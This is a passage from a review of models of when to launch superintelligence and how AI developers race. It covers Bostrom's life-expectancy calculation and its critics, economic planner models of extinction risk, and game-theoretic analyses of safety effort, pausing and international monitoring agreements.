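Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long people should wait to launch superintelligence if they want to live as long as possible. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery. The patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it, and waiting for a better surgeon helps only if the patient survives until one is available.

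In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence now or never build it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. The limit is this high mainly because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

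He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If they launch after t years, when the chance of catastrophe is P(t), their life expectancy is

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t)).

People's life expectancy in the model has two parts. The first is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years of life that follow if it does. People have a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile only if research raises the chance of success by about the same proportion.

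Suppose the risk today is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year. The first year lowers the risk to 45%, so the chance of success grows by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying during the wait. But each later year lowers the risk by fewer percentage points. After 9.4 years the risk reaches 18.6%, and people should launch then, because the gain from waiting another year no longer outweighs the risk of dying during it. Waiting that long raises their life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of them die before the launch. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is only eight months, and if it starts at 5%, they should launch at once.

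The next table gives Bostrom's results for other rates of progress, with the risk at which his formula makes launching the better choice.

| Yearly cut in risk from research | Launch once risk is below | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Best wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
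| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety research both favour launching soon. If research barely lowers the risk, people who wait die without gaining much. If it lowers the risk very quickly, most of the reduction comes within a year or two. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, when each year still helps but many years are needed. Slow research favours a long wait, however, when the starting risk is close to 100%. At 99%, even progress of 0.1% a year justifies waiting 58 years, and with no progress people should never launch.

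Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which overstates how many people would die during a short wait. The current rate is less than 0.8% (62 million deaths a year among about eight billion people), because most people alive today are still far from old age. At the current rate, the best wait in the worked example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, so the best wait is probably somewhere between the two.

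Raising the assumed lifespan above 1,400 years would change Bostrom's result very little. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader complained that the figure was arbitrary and that a lifespan of a million years would favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, but in his formula even an unlimited lifespan would raise the acceptable risk in the worked example only from 18.6% to 19.2%. A much shorter lifespan has a larger effect. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the best wait would be nearly 20 years, with a risk at launch of about 6%.

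Bostrom also varied how people value their extra years. Discounting future years by 3% a year makes a very long life less valuable and lengthens the wait in the worked example to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If each additional year is then worth less to someone who already has many, it rises to 8.4. These changes are modest, but they are much larger when research is slow. At 1% progress a year, the original case and these three variations give waits of zero, 29, zero and 4.4 years, so choosing how long to wait requires first settling how much people care about the distant future.

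People of different ages would also disagree about how long to wait. In the worked example, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Like older people, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, so Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would usually launch sooner.

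### Moving quickly, then pausing before deployment

The models so far assume that research lowers the risk at a constant rate. Like Larsen and colleagues, Bostrom expects research to be most productive late, once a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects progress to slow again as researchers solve the easier problems.

In one of his eight scenarios, the system is five years away, and until then research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system arrives, that annual rate rises to 70% for about three and a half months, drops to 25% for the next year and then returns to 5%. A starting risk of 50% falls to 39% in the first five years and to 20% in the next 1.3 years. The best pause ends then, because another year of research at the 5% rate would not reduce the risk enough to justify the deaths during that year.

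If people could also build the system sooner, their best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five slow years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. They would accept a 26% risk at launch instead of 20% to launch five years earlier. With a starting risk of 99%, hurrying no longer helps, and the best plan is to pause for 5.7 years after the system arrives at its normal date. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

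This advice depends on rates of progress that he chose as illustrations, and on somebody stopping at the critical moment, which Soares doubted. In this example, people who hurry and then fail to pause launch at a 50% risk.

A second problem is that keeping a finished system can itself be dangerous. Bostrom tested a doubling of the death rate once the system exists, which adds a hazard of 0.025 a year. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause remains 1.3 years, but with 20% it shrinks from about nine months to under four months. In Gan's scenario, a company that stands still in month 15 of the takeoff period faces a hazard of 0.051 a month, so two weeks of pausing add about as much hazard as Bostrom's doubling adds in a year. This is one reason pausing early is usually better in Gan's model, while pausing late is better in Bostrom's. If developers can keep a powerful system safely contained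 while they study it, pausing late is better.

Nobody will know the starting risk exactly, so Bostrom added safety tests to the model. People start by treating seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% as equally likely, and they test the system each time research cuts the risk by another fifth. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it fails. The tests help only if developers act on the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, because people no longer wait for systems that are probably safe.

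Bostrom doesn't treat his results as a policy recommendation, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He thinks it is less dangerous for the leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But any such lead is currently only a few months.

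### Objections from people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he is upset by the recklessness of Bostrom's conclusions. He first objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, after doing more than almost anyone to persuade people that they matter. Bostrom openly acknowledges this omission in his paper, but Häggström thinks the acknowledgement lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while others use them to justify racing ahead.

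Bostrom responded to similar complaints from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a better view and was worth examining separately. He added that governments already behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, since few politicians would call it harmless if everyone became infertile and lived out a pleasant life.

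Häggström also argues that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would give them the most years of good life. Many people want their grandchildren to grow up or humanity to continue, and would refuse a large risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people want an earlier one for their parents. But the wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to cancel it out. Bostrom accepted that people have this wish and said it belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

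Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When another reader asked who should decide, Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about policy. People who object to superintelligence cannot opt out of its risks the way a patient can refuse an operation, even one that would raise his life expectancy.

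Another reader pointed out that a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same effect on average life expectancy as certainly killing 97% of people to give the rest very long lives. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first would probably also destroy humanity's future. Bostrom replied that the simple model measures only effects on life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance.

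Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the benefits are distributed. If only one person in a hundred received the longer life, the highest risk of death at which AI would still raise the average would fall from 97% to about 25%, and the other ninety-nine would face that risk without benefiting. Some readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which the model cannot include because it counts every catastrophe as death.

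The assumption most likely to change in practice is that only superintelligence can extend life much. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the worked example would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Bostrom tested a more extreme case, in which medicine brings the death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as a superintelligent system exists. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years, it then becomes 6.3 years. He also notes that expecting such a breakthrough is enough to justify a longer wait. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense.

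A critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he admits it could greatly change the answer. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason for any pause to come late. In his view, funding research on ageing would make a delay less harmful to the people who live through it.

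### Counting everyone who might live

Someone who counts all future people reaches very different conclusions, because each year of delay no longer carries a 2.5% chance of losing everything. Deaths during the wait are still a loss, but other people are born, and humanity can still have a future. The lasting harm from delay is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. The best wait in the 2021 deployment model, with the same 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, was therefore nearly 40 years when this background risk was 0.1% a year. Bostrom's 9.4 years comes from almost the same calculation, with a yearly risk from waiting 25 times as high.

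Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. Background risk would make such a long delay absurd in practice, but on this view a few lost years matter very little by themselves.

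A reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, while their life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. For people who would give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. Life expectancy falls slowly at first as the delay extends past the date that maximizes it, so even mild concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait.

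### What economists let society choose

Economists have built models that weigh consumption against the risk of extinction. In these models, an imaginary planner acts for society as a whole. The planner's options differ from model to model.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster economic growth. The economy grows by 1.75% a year without transformative AI and might grow by 30% with it, but there is some chance that misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. The planner can refuse to build transformative AI or pay to make it safer, but cannot choose to build it later.

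The risk the planner accepts depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year accepts a risk of up to 45%. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the limit drops to 0.28%. Welfare then approaches a ceiling however rich people become, and the path without AI already reaches 99.7% of the welfare of the best path with it. A still faster decline lowers the limit to about 0.001%.

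Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes people rich and is certain to kill them later. The planner accepts this if extinction comes at least 42 years after AI takes control in the case with the 45% limit, or at least 196 years after in the case with the 0.28% limit. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and that the planner may prefer not to build transformative AI if the risk can't be brought to zero.

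Bostrom's model accepts risks near 20% while Growiec and Prettner's rejects 1%, mainly because Bostrom's people gain centuries of life and Growiec and Prettner's planner gains money. A person who is already comfortable gets little from being a hundred times richer, but may value a second century of healthy life almost as much as the first. The economist Charles Jones found the same contrast in 2024, in a model where the planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises the results, how long to run the AI depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer, and society should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Jones's planner can choose when to stop the AI but can't spend money to make it safer. His 2025 calculation of how much society should spend on reducing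 AI risk includes no option to postpone the danger.

Both of Jones's models and Growiec and Prettner's assume that the size of the risk is known. In *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that is still learning about the risk, where slow adoption gives people time to discover harms before a technology spreads. Society chooses how fast to adopt the technology, but does not buy safety research. *Technology Speed Limits* describes this kind of learning as learning by waiting, and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects only by using it more. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing may spread a harmful technology that nobody can withdraw.

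*Technology Speed Limits* combines the two. A company decides how quickly to scale up a technology that may be good or bad. It knows at least as much as a regulator does, but it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the rule that performs best in the worst case.

The best rule is a limit on how far the company may scale up the technology, updated as evidence comes in. At each date the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and the company may choose any level up to that. This works because the company is more willing to take risks than society is. If it stays below the limit anyway, it has probably learned something worrying, and society would want it to hold back too. The regulator can benefit from this caution without knowing anything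 about the company's private research.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning by doing and recommended a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments. When time also brings information, the limit has to change over time. The adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a good reason to abandon later. This matters for AI because companies will plan around a rule they expect the government to drop.

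The result supports a changing speed limit in principle, but it doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because stronger systems have done little serious harm and people have learned a great deal from them. Their model has only one company, so a speed limit cannot cause it to lose to a rival. The model treats delay as a choice but takes the pace of harm reduction as given, so it doesn't include a choice about safety spending.

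### Comparing delay with faster research

None of these models has a planner who divides a budget between delay and safety research. The closest is Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model, which Bostrom mentions and which adds safety progress from pausing and from investment. Bostrom takes the pace of research as given, but his formula still allows a rough comparison of the two routes.

Suppose a launch is due in five years, the risk today is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year. The risk at launch will be about 30%, and people alive today can expect to live about 875 more years on average. The best delay for them is another 4.4 years, which raises that average to about 910. If research progressed twice as fast, the average would rise to about 1,025 without a delay, because nobody would die during extra years of waiting. Research would have to progress only 19% faster to match the best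 delay, cutting the risk by nearly 12% a year instead of 10%.

The same 4.4-year delay is worth much more to someone who counts all future people and puts the background risk of extinction at 0.1% a year. To match it, research would have to progress 84% faster, cutting the risk by nearly 18% a year. Nobody knows what either improvement would cost. Using the real death rate instead of Bostrom's 2.5% would also make the delay more valuable to people alive today, raising the 19% closer to 84%.

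## Game models of racing, safety effort and agreements to slow down

In the planner models, society could postpone AI by deciding to. A single company usually can't, because transformative AI arrives when the first developer builds it. If the leading company waits while its rivals carry on as before, it can delay arrival by no more than its lead, however long it waits. Suppose the leader would get there in 24 months and its nearest rival in 30. If the leader waits a year, the rival builds transformative AI first, only six months later than the leader would have.

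The rival may also react, either speeding up because it now has a chance of winning or relaxing because the pressure has eased. Game theorists study this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Each company may want all of them to slow down, but still do better by racing as long as the others race. The game models of AI development all use assumed payoffs and risks, so they can show which way incentives push, but their percentages are not forecasts.

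### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models, in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

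Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

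The table shows the formulas' results for μ = 1, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability from the lowest possible level to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
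| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams and building trust. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it has little chance of winning carefully. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity. At that point, the runner-up no longer gains by taking more risk to overtake it. Two teams that know they are almost level therefore take hardly any precautions.

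Extra teams can lower the risk instead of raising it if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. With μ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

These results assume that the teams are alike before the draw, that they choose once, and that one winner takes everything. In the model, the losers cannot cause a disaster later, so it leaves out the danger from a careless developer who finishes second.

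*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that more competitors make a race more dangerous. The players in its model are firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, each hoping to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

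When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −30 to every firm, and AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. Building AGI is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so a firm without rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −9, while one that joins with an even chance of winning has an expected payoff of −5.5. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, Dziuda gives this as the reason firms keep racing. It could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions to speed up development. A rule that binds all the firms would relieve the pressure they put on one another.

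Models differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. In one that Polborn (2025) wrote alone, danger arises only with at least two competitors, but each additional one makes them less reckless, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience. A firm has more reason to wait if it can still earn good profits by arriving second.

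### When rivals can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so the teams cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Each picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (its maximum). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, both face a hazard λ of a disaster that would end their profits forever. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

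In the simplest version, λ is the same at any distance above the threshold. The outcome then depends on how λ compares with two amounts of profit growth:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing is worth the danger even when both companies race, and two companies that start level on the threshold will not keep to it permanently.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to the threshold are both equilibria.
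- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a company would rather slow down than race even against a rival that never slows, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The upper value is larger because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rival as well as growth.

In the middle range, companies can be stuck in a race that both dislike, only because each expects the other to keep racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead could keep to the threshold until its rival catches up and then race again. If the rival races throughout, the company earns about 1.5% less this way than by racing from the start. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the same wait would lead to permanent safety and higher profits for both.

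Pacing of this kind also needs safety research to be reasonably close behind the leader's capability. If the threshold is far below that capability, waiting for it to catch up takes too long, so the leader keeps racing.

Pacing also becomes harder when companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh modeled a case in which a company's new capability stays secret for a fixed time before deployment. A company that abandons pacing can use this time to build a lasting lead. Pacing then survives only if the secret period is short, or if the hazard is high enough to make companies slow down anyway. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the secret period by reporting on models before their release.

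This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model can use knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back, and threaten to race if it isn't. Transparency is therefore most useful when companies can respond to what they see. It may do harm if companies learn only that the race is close.

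Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't require a winner-takes-all prize, because its companies earn profits continuously. It does assume that the two companies are similar and both know where the safety threshold is. The threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies spend, so nobody in the model can choose to do more safety research.

### The prize for arriving first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) extended his one-company takeoff model to three competing companies. Each company chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, while safety research keeps its usual 5%. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three. Otherwise, each company keeps its business and one also wins a prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. Arriving early improves a company's chances without guaranteeing the prize. A company a year ahead of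 two rivals that are level with each other wins it 55% of the time, instead of a third.

If one of the three companies waits another month, it loses about 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and about 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Its delay also affects only a third of the total hazard, since the other two companies carry on. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 0.083. Under a common rule that slows all three equally, each company's chance of winning stays the same and the delay affects the whole hazard, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify the month.

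| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
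| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rules in the table maximise the companies' own joint payoff. Even companies that care about nobody else would choose a takeoff of almost six years if they could bind one another to it.

But the results for the three-company race depend on Gan's assumptions and are not a prediction. Gan set the reward for speed so that the companies would put 50% of their compute into capability research. If a head start mattered half as much, they would put in only 8%, and the risk would be 49%. In this model, a market where customers easily switch to a later, better AI system is therefore much less dangerous than a winner-takes-all market. The benefit of a common rule also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan refitted the model to a 25% risk at full speed, the rule lowered the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points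 instead of 69.

In the model, a company can also reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is a little over a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also expect rivals to slow down after a credible commitment, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, but Gan found that rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with the companies' other business.

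Companies would also stop racing if each published all its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each company's research would bring the danger closer for all of them. Gan calculates that they would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some results secret, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### Whether developers spend safety gains on speed

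Better safety research should lower the risk from a race, but companies may respond to it by racing faster. Armstrong and colleagues did not model safety research, though their formulas are easy to extend to two kinds of progress.

One kind of safety research reduces the speed a team loses by taking precautions. Suppose a new method halves the speed lost for each unit of safety, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Teams then use none of the gain to go faster, at least until they reach full safety. Each gives up exactly as much speed as before and gets twice as much safety. With five teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1, the risk falls from 80% to 60%. Halving the enmity between the teams would lower the risk by the same amount.

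The other kind of research makes carelessness less dangerous. Suppose it lowers the probability that an AI built without any precautions causes a disaster from 100% to 80%. Two teams with enmity of 1 respond by halving their safety level from 0.5 to 0.25, because each now loses less by taking risks and still wants to beat the other. The probability of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. It falls below 50% only if research makes carelessness less than half as dangerous as before. By then the teams have dropped every precaution, so they cannot give up any more safety for speed.

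Gan's companies give back a smaller part of the gain. He raised the productivity of safety research and let them choose their speed again.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their old pace | Risk after they speed up | Risk under a common rule with no limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
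| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

The companies offset between 26% and 34% of the improvement by racing harder, because an extra month removes less danger when safety research is better. If safety research became twice as productive, they would put all the compute they can into capability research. The takeoff period would then shrink from 18 months to less than 15, and transformative AI would arrive sooner.

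Extra safety effort has a similar effect. If every company had to give safety research 25% of its compute instead of 5%, the risk would be about 46% if they kept to their old pace. But the companies would shift more compute from serving customers to capability research, which would raise the risk to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised audits of their safety controls but no limit on speed. He argues that the audits could lower the risk, but that each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

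In this model, a common rule that delays AI by at most a year leaves a 47% risk with ordinary safety research. Doubling the productivity of safety research while the race continues leaves 44%, so it reduces the risk slightly more than a year of joint delay. A longer joint delay reduces it much further, to about 6% under a common rule with no time limit. If safety research achieved nothing, however, companies would not slow down at all, whether racing or under a common rule, because waiting would only prolong the danger.

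In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint more likely because companies give up less growth by waiting for safety research. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3, if the safety threshold moves at half of the companies' top speed, the hazard is too low for pacing and they race. At 80% of top speed, they may race or pace. At 90%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. When they pace, the companies advance along with the threshold, so faster safety progress also speeds them up, but this adds no risk.

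An improvement too small to stop the race still helps in their model if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Raising the threshold's speed from 50% to 75% of the companies' top speed halves the cumulative hazard of a race by any given date, and switching from racing to pacing eliminates it. But with this kind of hazard, companies may still race even when safety research almost keeps up with their top speed, because they stay close to the threshold and have less to fear from a race.

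Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modeled what happens when each firm has extra resources to spend on safety or speed. The extra resources always bring AGI sooner. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, they can still make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has room to pursue both aims. Above the critical number of firms the researchers found, extra resources make AGI riskier. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few competitors. A cautious public project might do better, since it offers a safer way to reach AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

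Whether developers offset a safety gain by taking more risks depends largely on what the research changes. They have a reason to hold back if it makes being careful easier or shortens the wait until a system is safe, but a reason to rush if it makes rushing less dangerous. Much research probably does some of both. For example, a cheap way to monitor an AI system for sabotage lets a careful company stay careful for less money, but it may also persuade a hurried one that it can skip other tests.

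### How long an agreement to pause can last

A government can impose a common rule on its own companies, but two rival countries have to agree on one and check that both obey it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but it has less to copy as it gets closer, and its own research is slow.

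If the leader pauses alone for those 12 months, the risk of a global catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 80% in a full-speed race to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%, but a joint pause can last longer, and after 24 months the risk is 7%. A slowdown by the leader alone can also increase the global risk. A domestic monthly risk cap raises it to 97%, and a domestic rule imposing a lag on the models used for research raises it to 87%. Both rules lower the leader's own risk, but they raise the global risk because the follower catches up when AI is at its most dangerous.

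All these percentages rest on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either country completes the takeoff period. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk. This assumption affects the value of a joint pause more than anything the two governments do in the model.

The agreement to pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and get 1.

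Monitoring can deter cheating if a country that discovers it in time will restart its own programme. The cheater then gets 1 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of discovery is enough, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff for keeping the agreement. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country in Gan's example.

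The agreement weakens over time because compute keeps growing during the pause. The follower's visible capability stays the same, but with more chips a secret programme could catch up sooner. The leader then has less time to discover it, so the countries have to monitor more intensively to keep the chance of discovery at 32%.

| Month of the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Payoff from the agreement after that cost |
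|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1, so the agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would want to pay for the inspections. The next table shows how the last workable month changes when Gan varies one condition at a time.

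| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
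| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

After 31.8 months, Gan's 36-month pause is too close to its end for a secret programme to catch up. In a longer pause with half-price monitoring, the agreement would probably fail after about three years. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so on these assumptions it would need even cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute. If the countries also stopped adding chips, a secret programme would need the same 12 months to catch up at any point in the pause. The agreement could then last much longer, unless better algorithms had the same effect as more chips.

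Countries with similar AI capabilities find it harder to agree to slow down than countries where one is clearly ahead, because a clear leader has time to respond to a violation before its rival catches up. Between equals, the agreement depends on how long a lead either country would need before it could exploit that lead. If six months is enough, no affordable amount of monitoring will make the agreement work.

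A brief lead may not be decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still completes the takeoff period first once it restarts. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead to gain something, such as a military advantage. The game also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both governments believe the inspectors' findings.

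Gan had no evidence for the payoffs, so the finding that growing compute makes an agreement fail sooner is much more certain than the month in which it fails. When he replaced the assumed risks with those from his own takeoff scenario, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than race, so its threat to restart is not believable. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts barely more than a day. Gan did not model repeated renewals, which might make cooperation easier.

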